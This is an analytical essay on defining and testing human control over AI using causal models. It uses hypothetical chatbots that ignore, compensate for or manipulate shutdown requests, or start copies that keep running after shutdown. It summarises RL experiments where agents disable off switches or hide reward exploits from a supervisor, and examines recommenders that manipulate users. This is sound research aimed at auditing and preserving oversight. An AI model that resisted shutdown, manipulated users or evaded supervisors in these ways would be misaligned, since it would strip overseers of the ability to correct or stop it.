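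They therefore rank possible situations by how normal they are, allowing for ties and for situations that can't be compared. "Normal" can refer to statistical frequency, but also to morality, law, an institution's policy or the way a machine is supposed to work. When we change X and hold W fixed to show that X is a cause, the resulting situation must now be at least as normal as the actual one. In the bodyguard example, the second bodyguard would then add poison although the first has not added the antidote, contrary to their plan. This is less normal than what happened, so the antidote is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock build this requirement into the 2005 definition, and Halpern says it carries over unchanged to the 2015 one.

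For the chatbot, the situation to assess is H = 1, B = 0, S = 1. In the timer case, the user asked the chatbot to carry on and the timer failed to go off. A broken timer is less normal than a working one, so the user's request would no longer count as a cause of the shutdown. In the override case, the user asked the chatbot to carry on and it did. If our norm is that chatbots should do as users say, this is normal, so the request remains a cause. These verdicts are the reverse of the intuitive ones. A modeller could restore the intuitive verdicts by treating timers as unusual devices and overriding as this chatbot's normal behaviour, but the same equations allow either ranking of what is normal.

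Halpern and Hitchcock accept that causal judgments will then vary with people's norms. They argue that these judgments of actual causation assign responsibility after the fact, and that the structural equations, not the judgments, are objective. Their ranking does not change which counterfactuals are true. It can therefore affect whether the user counts as having caused the shutdown, but not whether the shutdown depends on a request, which the equations determine.

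It works better to ask who controls the backup, which the causal model can represent directly. Let T = 1 if the user switched the timer on that morning, and let B = H × T, so that the timer goes off only if someone has set it. Changing only the evening request still doesn't change S, and neither does changing only T. But do(H = 1, T = 0) gives B = 0 and S = 1, so the two decisions jointly control the shutdown. If the override belongs to the AI's policy and no person can switch it off, no set of human decisions gives this result. The model therefore distinguishes the timer from the override by whether a person controls it, without appealing to norms.

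The answer changes sensibly with the facts. If the manufacturer set the timer, the user has control only jointly with the manufacturer. If engineers can disable the override, they and the user also have joint control. A specification therefore has to list whose decisions count, because an off switch that works only with the manufacturer's cooperation may not reassure the user much.

The intuition also comes partly from details that the three variables leave out. The user with the timer controlled whether the chatbot was running at eleven that night. If we restore O, the chatbot's own response, then O = H in the timer case, so the user controlled what the chatbot did even though the timer determined the final result. Under the override, O = 0 whatever the user asks. These differences disappear if the makers build the timer into the chatbot's response and have it act immediately.

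### Control as influence and control as achieving goals

Two other accounts do not start from dependence. *The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (Sartor and Lorini, 2021) analyses how one agent can influence the behaviour of another autonomous agent, human or artificial, and when that influence amounts to control over whether good or bad values are realised. The analysis uses STIT ("seeing to it that") logic, a logic of agency. In its basic form, an agent sees to a result if the agent's choice guarantees it whatever the other agents choose. A common stricter form also requires that the result was not already guaranteed.

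*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that are foregone conclusions don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting the sun to rise. Control also requires being able to change one's goals, and either a person or a group can set them.

Applied to the three cases, these accounts compare with the causal ones as follows.

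| Account | Timer | Override by the AI | Unanimous committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint dependence on human decisions | Control if a person can cancel the timer | No control | Any two members have control |
| Actual causation, 2015 version | The request is a cause | The request is a cause | Each vote is part of a cause |
| Influence on another's choice | Control over the chatbot's response, but not over the final result | Influence without control | Any two members have control |
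| Setting and achieving goals | Control if the user set the timer | No control | The committee has control |

On the influence account, the user with the timer influences the chatbot's choice by getting it to stop when it would otherwise have continued until midnight, even though the timer had already guaranteed that it would be off by morning. The override case shows why influence and control need separate definitions. The user's request affects the chatbot's behaviour, since it determines whether the chatbot has to override anything, but it cannot change whether the conversation ends.

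For the committee, STIT logic sets a stricter condition than dependence does. Any two overseers who vote for shutdown guarantee it, whatever the third does, but one overseer alone cannot. In a two-to-one vote, each member of the majority still passes the dependence test, because that test holds the other votes fixed as they were cast. A guarantee has to hold however the others vote. An overseer who must vote before knowing the others' votes can rely only on a guarantee.

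On the goal-based account, if a user finds the timer already running, achieving the goal of having the system off by morning does not indicate control, because the system would be off by then anyway. If the user set the timer, the user is in control, because the timer is one of the means by which the user pursues the goal. Under the override, the user gets the shutdown but could not have switched to the goal of continuing the conversation. The committee can set and achieve either goal, but a single overseer can do so only when at least one colleague agrees.

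Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems, as long as people can still achieve what they care about. On their account, people can therefore lose control in ways that no test of an off switch would detect, such as when a court is so flooded with AI-generated fake evidence that it can no longer do its work. But their definition leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. To apply the definition, a proof checker would need someone to specify the goals and how often people must achieve them, whereas the dependence test needs only the decisions, the outcome and the equations that connect them.

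## How an AI's policy can leave human decisions without effect

A path of arrows from a person's decision to an outcome does not guarantee control, because the AI's policy supplies some of the functions along the path. In the chatbot's graph, one arrow runs from the request H to the response O, and another runs from O to S, which represents whether the chatbot is still running. The first arrow, which Everitt and colleagues call an information link, means only that the chatbot can see the request. Under the policy O = 1, the response is the same whatever the request, so H has no effect on S even though the graph still contains a path from H to S.

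A human decision is *causally idle* with respect to an outcome if, under the AI's policy, no intervention on the decision changes the outcome in any background setting. An AI can make a decision idle by ignoring it, acting on a prediction of it, compensating for it afterwards, or closing off options before the person decides.

### Ignoring and predicting

An AI needs no skill to ignore a request to stop, but ignoring it keeps the AI running only if every path from the person to the outcome passes through the AI. The general model that Carey and Everitt use also allows a direct arrow from H to S, for cases where someone can pull the plug. Suppose the chatbot runs only if it decides to and the user leaves it plugged in, so that S = H × O. If O = 1, then S = H, and the user can stop the chatbot even if it ignores requests. The request has no effect only under O = 0 and O = 1 − H, and the chatbot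 is always off under both policies, so no user can be stuck with a chatbot that keeps running.

A policy that acts on a prediction of the user's decision is harder to spot, because the result usually matches what the user would have asked for. Suppose a user ends the conversation at ten most evenings, and the chatbot has learned to close the window at five to ten. On the one evening when the user wants to stay longer, the window still closes. In the model, let F be a forecast of H that the chatbot computes from the user's history, and let O = F. F depends on the causes of H but not on H itself, so do(H = h) does not change F, O or S. The policy that reads L is the special case in which the forecast is never wrong.

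If the forecast is right 95% of the time, the chatbot does what the user wanted in 95% of conversations, but the user has no control over shutdown. Such a system can still be desirable. Carey and Everitt point out that constant supervision may be impractical, and that an AI could then act on preferences it has inferred from earlier interactions. A forecast also doesn't reduce the user's control if a request can still correct it, for example if the chatbot prepares to close at ten but waits for the user to tell it to.

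### Compensating

A direct arrow from the person to the outcome gives no protection against an AI that undoes the person's effect. Let H now be the number of conversations a user starts in a day, from 0 to 3, and let D be the number the chatbot starts by opening new windows, also from 0 to 3. The total is

Y = H + D

Suppose training has given the chatbot a target of exactly three conversations a day, and it sees H before it chooses D. It sets D = 3 − H, so Y is 3 whatever the user does. The chatbot that overrides only unwelcome requests works the same way, because it acts exactly when the user's choice would otherwise change the result.

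How much the chatbot can compensate depends on how many windows it can open. The table gives Y when the chatbot gets as close to its target as it can.

| H | Y if D can only be 0 | Y if D can be 0 or 1 | Y if D can be 0 to 2 | Y if D can be 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the chatbot can open only one window a day, most of Y's dependence on H returns. Y is then 1, 2, 3 or 3, and only the choice between two and three conversations makes no difference. In general, if the chatbot can open at most k windows, Y is the smaller of H + k and 3, and the user can bring about 4 − k different totals. Capping what the AI can do therefore gives control back to the user without changing the AI's goal.

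The user loses control here because the chatbot responds to the user's choice. If the chatbot ignored H and opened one window every day, Y would equal H + 1, and each choice by the user would affect the total. Under D = 3 − H, the chatbot offsets every change in H, so Y is always 3. An auditor who checked only whether the AI responds to people would rate this policy highest, even though it leaves the user with no influence on the total.

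Under D = 3 − H, the user's choice still determines who starts the conversations, which may matter to someone who dislikes interruptions. A decision is idle only relative to a particular outcome, so anyone who claims that a person has control has to specify the outcome.

### Cancelling paths

Each conversation the user adds raises Y by one along the direct path from H to Y. It also leads the chatbot to open one window fewer, which lowers Y by one along the path through D, so the two effects cancel. Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually assume that such cancellation does not happen. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines this assumption, called faithfulness, as the requirement that every independence in the data follow from the structure of the graph. Here Y is independent of H because Y is always 3, but that independence does not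 follow from the graph's structure, which has two paths from H to Y.

Faithfulness can fail in two ways, according to *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026), and they match ignoring and compensating. In a linear model, write a for the direct effect of H on Y, b for the effect of H on D, and c for the effect of D on Y. The total effect of H on Y is

a + bc

If H affects Y only through the AI, then a = 0. If the AI also ignores H, then b = 0, and the total is zero. The total can also be zero when all three coefficients are nonzero. In the compensation example, a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, so the total is 1 + (−1)(1) = 0.

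Hesslow described the classic example of cancelling paths in 1976. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects are equally large, people who take the pill get thrombosis as often as people who do not. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) adds that observational data cannot reveal this particular cancellation, because a graph in which the pill has no effect on thrombosis fits the same independences.

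Researchers accept the assumption because an exact balance looks like a coincidence. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) explains that in linear models with Gaussian noise, the unfaithful cases form surfaces within the space of possible coefficients. A surface has no volume, so coefficients drawn at random would almost never land on one. But training does not draw the chatbot's coefficients at random. If the chatbot earns reward for hitting its target, training pushes b towards −1 because that value cancels the user's effect.

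Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, makes this argument about control systems in general, such as thermostats and cruise control. In one of his simulations, a controller held a quantity near a fixed target against an outside disturbance. The quantity was the sum of the controller's output and the disturbance, just as Y is the sum of D and H. Its correlation with the disturbance was 0.043, which Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the disturbance and the controller's output was −0.999, although the controller measured only the quantity, not the disturbance, and corrected any error. The same patterns appeared when the controller's settings were changed, so they were not a coincidence.

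In the chatbot's case, the person's decision is the disturbance, so an AI can cancel the effect of people's decisions without seeing them. A chatbot that only counts the day's conversations, and opens a chat window whenever the count falls behind, can hold the total near three without recording who started each one.

An algorithm that assumed faithfulness would infer from the chatbot's logs that no path leads from H to Y. It would be right that the user has no control under the present policy, but wrong about the mechanism, which does contain a path from H to Y. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because if the makers block new windows (do(D = 0)), then Y = H and the user immediately has full control.

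Kennaway describes the "Test for the Controlled Variable", a procedure for finding a hidden controller. The experimenter varies something that ought to move a quantity by a visible mechanism. If the quantity barely moves, the experimenter looks for something else that moves in the opposite direction. For the chatbot, testers could ask some users to start fewer conversations, notice that the total stays at three, and then find the extra windows. The changes must be small and slow enough for the controller to offset. People keep some control when their changes exceed those limits. With only one window a day, the chatbot cannot offset a user who stops altogether, and a user who acts faster than the chatbot can correct has an effect until it catches up.

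### Closing off options in advance

An AI can also act before the person decides, for example by setting up other agents to carry on its work. Let K = 1 if the chatbot starts a copy of itself early in the evening, and suppose the copy takes no requests. S equals 1 if either of them is running:

S = max(O, K)

Under the policy K = 1 and O = H, the chatbot stops when the user asks for shutdown, but the copy continues, so S = 1. S is also 1 when the user asks the chatbot to carry on, so the chatbot obeys every request but no request changes S. This policy would pass a test of O in every background setting, and only a test of S that counts the copy can rule it out. Carey and Everitt therefore define S as whether the system and any agents it has created have shut down.

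Once the copy is running, the chatbot cannot restore the user's control by being more obedient. But the user may have had control earlier. If the chatbot needed permission to start the copy, S depends on the user's answer at nine o'clock, not their request at ten. A model needs more than one human decision node to show this. With a node for each point at which someone could intervene, we can find the last choice that still changes the outcome.

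If the chatbot removes the "shut down" button from the screen instead, the modeller has to define H carefully. If H is the message the chatbot receives, setting H to "shut down" still stops the chatbot, even though users can no longer send that message. To capture this loss, the modeller needs separate variables for what the user tries to do and what the chatbot receives. The user's attempt is then idle, because without the button it no longer affects the message.

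### Before and after the AI fixes its policy

So far the AI's policy has been fixed. Now suppose that the chatbot with the daily target cannot observe H. It predicts that the user will start no conversations, so it sets D = 3. If the user then starts two, Y = 2 + 3 = 5. But if the chatbot has this information before it sets D, it sets D = 1 and Y stays at 3. The equation for Y and the chatbot's goal are the same in both cases, but the user's choice changes Y only when the chatbot lacks the information.

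To represent this difference between interventions made before and after the AI fixes its policy, Hammond and colleagues add a variable for the rule behind each decision and one for the function behind each ordinary variable. An intervention made afterwards changes H itself, while one made beforehand changes the function that produces H, and the AI's rule can respond to that change. Hammond and colleagues explain that the distinction depends on what the agents know when they decide, not on the order of events. For example, a secret change that the user made last week counts as "after", while an announced change that takes effect next month counts as "before".

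In their example, a worker may go to university before applying to a firm with an automated hiring system, which treats a degree as a sign of a hard worker. If somebody sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the system still interprets degrees the same way. If a public lottery decides who attends, a degree is no longer evidence of hard work, and the system's best policy is to offer everyone a job.

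In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain what the distinction means in practice for systems that learn by repetition. A change "before" holds in every episode, so the learner can adjust to it. A change "after" occurs in a single episode once learning has finished. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, so a trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is. They compare the frozen policy to a thermostat, which will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change.

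The test should therefore depend on the claim. "This user can stop this conversation tonight" is about one decision that the policy did not anticipate, so the test should intervene after the policy is fixed. "People can reduce the time they spend with chatbots by changing their habits" is about a lasting change, and developers will retrain their systems in response to it, so the test has to let the policy adapt. Claims about a new law or a company's oversight rule also need a test that lets the policy adapt. If the model is frozen, even a lasting change counts as an intervention after the policy is fixed, until the next round of training.

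The two tests can give different results for the same people. Suppose the chatbot must pick one value of D for everybody, and training minimises the average squared distance between Y and 3. Half of the users start no conversations and half start two, so the average is one and the best choice is D = 2, which gives totals of 2 and 4. If a single user goes from starting none to starting two, their total rises from 2 to 4. But if every user starts one more conversation and the makers retrain the chatbot, the best choice becomes D = 1 and the totals are again 2 and 4. Each user therefore controls their own total, even though all the users together cannot shift the average total by changing their habits in this way.

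When the policy can adapt, several policies may serve a goal equally well. If the target were *at least* three conversations, a chatbot that sees H could meet it with D = 3 − H or with D = 3 every day. The user's decision has no effect under the first policy and its full effect under the second. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) handles this by applying each causal question to a set of policies, for example by checking whether something holds in all the equilibria of a game. A guarantee of human control has to hold for every policy that training might produce.

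### Do learning agents adapt to overrides?

An opportunity to adapt does not mean that a learning system will take it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, in settings where something can replace the action the program chose. A supervisor who interrupts a robot is one example. They compared four algorithms, which differ in how they allow for such overrides:

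- Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, as if the agent will be free to take it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the agent's current policy would choose next, whether or not an override replaces it.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that in fact comes next, after any override.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

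Langlois and Everitt proved that, with enough exploration, the first two converge on the values that would be correct if there were no overrides. Their result for Q-learning extends one that Orseau and Armstrong published in 2016.

They then ran all four algorithms in three small environments. In the first, which they designed, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either, it can work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward to gain one extra point. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real episode and the agent loses 3 points. In the second environment, a supervisor may interrupt the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the third, the agent can drink whisky on its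 way for a small reward, after which random moves often replace its own.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit | Yes | No |
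| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the first environment, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept running into the supervisor's check and losing points. Empirical Sarsa accounted for the check in its planning and stayed in the simulation, where nobody would stop it. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in simulation so that it can exploit the flaw in the reward once it is in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms that earned the least reward may be the best to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

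In the other two environments, a designer would want an agent that leaves its off switch alone and doesn't drink the whisky. No algorithm did both, because each one either takes interference with its future actions into account or ignores it, whether the interference comes from a supervisor or from a drink. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can get both behaviors only if they can present one kind of interference to the algorithm as an override and the other as an ordinary part of the environment.

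The results also show that whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on the quantity it optimises. After testing Q-learning and Sarsa in 2017, Leike and colleagues had suggested that the difference lay between "off-policy" algorithms, which can learn the value of one policy while following another, and "on-policy" ones, which learn about the policy they follow. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. These experiments are several years old and used environments with a handful of states, so they are poor evidence about how a large language model would behave. They do show that reward-based training does not always teach a system to work around the people who override it.

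### Idle decisions and determined decisions

The agents that got around the supervisor did so in two ways. If an agent disables its off switch, later attempts to use the switch have no effect. The agent that evolution strategies produced in the first environment does not interfere with the supervisor's ability to abort. The supervisor aborts only after seeing an exploit in simulation, and the agent makes sure the supervisor never sees one there. The supervisor's decision still has an effect, because an intervention that made the supervisor abort anyway would end the episode, but the agent has determined what that decision will be.

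A chatbot can do the same to its users. In the six-variable model, suppose the chatbot can read L at the start and manipulates only the users who would otherwise leave. Its policy is M = 1 − L and O = H. Users who value the conversation have L = 1 and M = 0, so H = M xor L = 1. Users who do not value it have L = 0 and M = 1, so H is also 1. Every user therefore asks the chatbot to continue, and it does.

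In normal use, this chatbot runs exactly as much as one with the policy O = 1. But do(H = 0) shuts it down in both background settings, so it passes the basic test, which the one with O = 1 fails. As with manipulate-obey, setting H directly bypasses the manipulation, so an auditor can detect the manipulation only by intervening on M and observing H.

The two problems need different remedies. If users become immune to manipulation, so that H = L, the manipulative chatbot stops for everyone who wants it to (S = L), but the chatbot with O = 1 keeps running. Protecting people's judgment restores their control when an AI has determined their decisions, but not when their decisions have no effect.

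Even the first of these results holds only if the chatbot keeps its policy. If its makers retrain it on users who can no longer be manipulated, and still reward it for conversation time, it can switch to O = 1. The decisions it used to determine would then have no effect.

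## Incentives to respond to human decisions and incentives to influence them

Everitt and colleagues show how to anticipate, before any training, whether an AI might ignore or manipulate its users. Their criteria use only the causal influence diagram, without the functions or probabilities, to establish whether an optimal policy could have an incentive to respond to a variable, and whether it could have an incentive to influence it. When the variable is a human decision H, designers usually want the AI to respond to H and to have no incentive to influence it.

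The utility node in these diagrams stands for the agent's own objective. The examples below give the chatbot one of two objectives, T or U. T is conversation time, which equals 1 if the chatbot carries on and 0 if it stops. U is the user's utility from the six-variable model, and it is the objective when the makers train the chatbot to serve the user. The diagrams leave out S because it always copies O.

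### Useful observations

An observation can improve a decision only if it carries information about something the decision affects. The graph alone can sometimes rule this out, by a test called d-separation. Take any path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and suppose that we already know the values of a set Z of other variables. Z blocks the path if the path contains either of these:

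- a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C whose middle variable B is in Z
- a collider A → B ← C where neither B nor anything downstream of B is in Z

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. They are then independent given Z, whatever the functions in the model.

The chatbot model contains a fork, H ← L → U. A user's request (H) is evidence about their utility (U) because both depend on their values (L), but once we know L, the request gives no further information about utility through this path. The model also contains a collider, M → H ← L. Whether the chatbot manipulates (M) is not by itself evidence about the user's values, but since H = M xor L, anyone who knows both M and H can work out L.

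Let D be the agent's decision, Pa^D the variables it observes, and U^D the utility nodes downstream of D. An observation X is nonrequisite if

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where ⊥ means that the variables after the bar d-separate X from U^D. In words, the decision and the agent's other observations block every path from X to the utility that the agent can affect. Any other observation is requisite.

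A variable X has value of information if the agent can achieve strictly higher expected utility by observing X before making its decision D. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits value of information for X exactly when X is requisite in the diagram formed by adding an arrow from X to D. This result applies only to variables that D does not affect, since otherwise the added arrow would create a loop.

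In all of these results, saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that the incentive is possible. The criterion is sound, so if X fails it, X has no value of information under any choice of functions and probabilities that fits the diagram. It is also complete, so if X passes, X has value of information under at least one such choice, though not necessarily under every one.

Soundness holds because, given the decision and everything else the agent sees, a nonrequisite observation carries no information about the utility that the decision can affect. The agent could pick one possible value of that observation, always act as if it had seen that value, and expect as much utility as before. To show completeness, the proof constructs a model in which a requisite observation is indispensable. In the simplest case, L is a fair coin flip, H copies it, and the agent scores only if its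 decision matches L, so an agent that cannot see H can only guess.

### When an optimal AI responds to a request

A policy responds to X if, in some background setting ε, some intervention on X changes the decision:

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The graphical criterion uses the *minimal reduction* of the diagram, which we get by deleting the arrow into D from every nonrequisite observation. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D. The criterion is sound because there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations, and such a policy can respond only to variables that affect those observations.

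For H, this applies the some-setting test of control to every optimal policy, with the chatbot's response as the outcome. It is a weak requirement. In the six-variable model with U as the objective, respect-obey and manipulate-invert are both optimal and both respond to H, even though manipulate-invert does the opposite of what people ask.

The first example is the chatbot that maximises conversation time, whose diagram is L → H → O → T. The decision O blocks the only path from the request H to T, so the request is nonrequisite and there is no response incentive on it. The only optimal policy is to continue the conversation regardless of what the user asks.

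Now suppose the makers change the objective to U. The arrows are L → H → O, L → U and O → U. The chatbot does not observe L, so the path H ← L → U is open. The request is therefore requisite, and the diagram admits a response incentive on it. Suppose also that there is no manipulation, that the request matches the user's values nine times in ten, and that U = O(2L − 1) as before.

| What the chatbot observes | Best policy | Expected U |
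|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always carry on, or always stop | 0 |
| H | O = H | 0.4 |
| L, with or without H | O = L | 0.5 |

If we then add an arrow from L to O, the chatbot also observes the user's values. L now blocks the path H ← L → U, and O blocks H → O → U. Conditioning on O opens the collider on the path H → O ← L → U, but L still blocks that path. The request is now nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction drops the arrow from H to O, leaving no directed path from H to the decision.

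Given the diagram, at least one optimal policy ignores the request. With these numbers, the only optimal policy is O = L, under which the request has no causal effect. A more obedient chatbot would score worse, because under this objective every request that conflicts with L is a mistake by the user.

Observing L is worth 0.1 to a chatbot that already sees H. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that an agent that cannot observe a valuable variable may infer it from what it does see, or may find a way to observe it directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. The chatbot has a reason to heed requests only while it is uncertain about what users value, and the same objective gives it a reason to remove that uncertainty.

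The user who enjoys the conversation but has to leave for work shows what U leaves out. To represent people who value being obeyed for its own sake, add an arrow from H to U, and subtract a penalty c from the utility whenever O ≠ H. The direct path from H to U is open whatever else the chatbot knows, so the request is requisite again. The penalty affects the choice only when the request conflicts with L:

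| L | H | Utility if the chatbot obeys | Utility if it disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − c |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −c |

Obeying is better in both rows when c is greater than 1. If c is 0.5, the best policy is still O = L, and the request has no response incentive even though the diagram admits one. The diagram is the same for every positive c, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

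A large penalty creates a response incentive only if the chatbot has users whose requests differ from what it believes about their values. If requests always matched values, the policy O = L would never disobey anyone, so it would be optimal for every c.

A response incentive can also be missing when following people's wishes is optimal but other policies are too. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender system that knows whether a user prefers comedy or drama and can show either genre or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their preference, and the system scores 1 if the user watches. Showing users what they prefer and showing everyone addictive content are both optimal. The second policy never responds to the preference, so there is no response incentive on the preference, even though the diagram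 admits one.

A designer wants a response incentive for an off switch, but wants to exclude one in other settings, such as university admissions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. The diagram admits a response incentive on race even though the predictor never observes race. Removing high school from the predictor's inputs removes the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the attribute would change the prediction.

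### When an AI gains by changing a request

A variable X has value of control if the agent could do better by choosing the function for X as well as its own policy:

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π, g} E_π[U_g]

Here g is a soft intervention that replaces the function for X. A diagram admits value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node.

For the chatbot with U as its objective, the answer depends on the diagram. When the chatbot sees only the request, control of H has value through the path H → O → U. If requests always matched values, expected utility would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* calls this an incentive for information, because the gain comes from a more informative request. When the chatbot also sees L, the path disappears and control of the request has no value. When users value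 being obeyed, the arrow from H to U gives the chatbot a direct reason to prefer some requests to others, because it avoids the penalty when people ask for what it would have done anyway.

Value of control ignores whether the agent can influence the variable at all. In the diagrams so far, the request comes before the chatbot's only decision, so the chatbot cannot affect it. The instrumental control incentive adds this condition. It exists on X, in a situation where the agent observes pa^D, if for every optimal policy π* there is an alternative decision d such that

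E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]

The term U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual: the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under the decision d, while everything that does not depend on X stayed as it is under the optimal policy. If this differs from the actual utility, the decision affects utility partly through X.

The graphical criterion is a directed path from D through X to a utility node. If no path leads from D to X, the decision cannot change X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, which proves soundness. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues let every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the final utility equals the decision. Choosing 1 then gives a utility of 1, and setting X to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen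 0 reduces the utility to 0.

The definition covers only one decision, but the chatbot makes two. It decides whether to manipulate (M) before the user makes the request, and how to respond (O) afterwards. Decision analysts assign a policy to the later decision, which turns it into an ordinary variable, and then analyse the earlier one. The table shows this analysis for four combinations, assuming that H = M xor L and that the chatbot sees L before choosing M. The fifth column gives the expected objective when H takes the value that the other choice of M would have produced.

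| Objective | Policy for O | Best M | Expected objective | With H as under the other M | Instrumental control incentive on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | O = H | M = 1 − L | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| T | O = 1 | Either | 1 | 1 | No |
| U | O = H | M = 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | Yes |
| U | O = L | Either | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |

The chatbot has an incentive to influence the request only if it will later obey that request. When O = H, the path M → H → O leads to the objective, so changing what people ask for changes how well the chatbot achieves it. Making an AI obedient without changing its objective can therefore give it an incentive to manipulate the people it obeys.

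An instrumental control incentive on H is not always harmful. When the objective is U, the incentive exists because manipulating the request would lower the user's utility, so the agent does best by leaving the request alone. The criterion shows that influence over the request affects the agent's objective, but not how the agent would use that influence.

The answer also depends on the policy assigned to O. A chatbot that maximises T and chooses both decisions freely can reach the highest score either by manipulating and obeying or by never stopping, and only the first plan uses the request. Analysing one decision at a time cannot determine which plan training will find. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Lee and Bareinboim that gives a criterion for which observations improve performance when there are several decisions.

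The names of these concepts have changed since 2019. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* said that an agent had an "intervention incentive" on any variable with value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that this definition includes things no agent could bring about. For example, a chess program would have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Likewise, a pilot would have an "observation incentive" for the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Their paper introduced two concepts for the incentives that actually shape a policy, and the 2021 paper renamed one.

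| Question | 2019 term | 2020 term | 2021 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it help to observe X? | Observation incentive | | Value of information |
| Would it help to set X? | Intervention incentive | | Value of control |
| Does every optimal policy respond to X? | | Response incentive | Response incentive |
| Can the decision affect utility through X? | | Control incentive | Instrumental control incentive |

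### Redesigning a recommender system

The standard example of an instrumental control incentive over people is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns reward for clicks. It chooses the posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the influenced opinions.

Every variable in this diagram except the decision has value of control, including the user's original opinions, which the system cannot change. But only the clicks and the influenced opinions, which lie on the path from posts to clicks, have an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a system might exploit this path by choosing posts that stir strong emotions, which would get more clicks if it is easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

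The posts will always affect the user's opinions to some extent, so the redesign changes the system's objective instead. The system now earns reward for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. No path leads from influenced opinions to reward, so the system no longer has an incentive to change them. It still has an incentive to choose posts with high predicted clicks, so it still shows people things that interest them.

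The redesign works only if the predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts. If the data came from users whose opinions had already shifted, the model could reward the system for shifting them. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on users who each saw a single post. They also warn that the objective may contain a proxy for users' opinions, meaning another variable that tends to change together with them. The system may then change opinions just as it would if it had an incentive to.

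A designer can also cut the path at different places on different runs. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* analyses a system that answers questions and earns reward for correct predictions. If investors trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may cause the bankruptcy, so the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2017, which is to toss a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The answer can therefore affect the world only when the system has nothing to gain from doing so. This remedy requires scoring answers that nobody has read, so it does not work for a chatbot whose objective is conversation time.

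### Leaving out the effects that run through people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the redesign. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Specifying which beliefs the system should encourage would be difficult and perhaps unethical, so their method removes any incentive to influence them.

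Let Z be the delicate variables, ā a default action, and π the policy that the agent expects to follow later. In a background setting ε, the path-specific objective scores an action a, up to a constant, by

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

This is the utility that would result if the agent took action a while the delicate variables developed as they would have under the default action. The score includes the effects of a along every other path. Since a cannot change the value of Z used in the score, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

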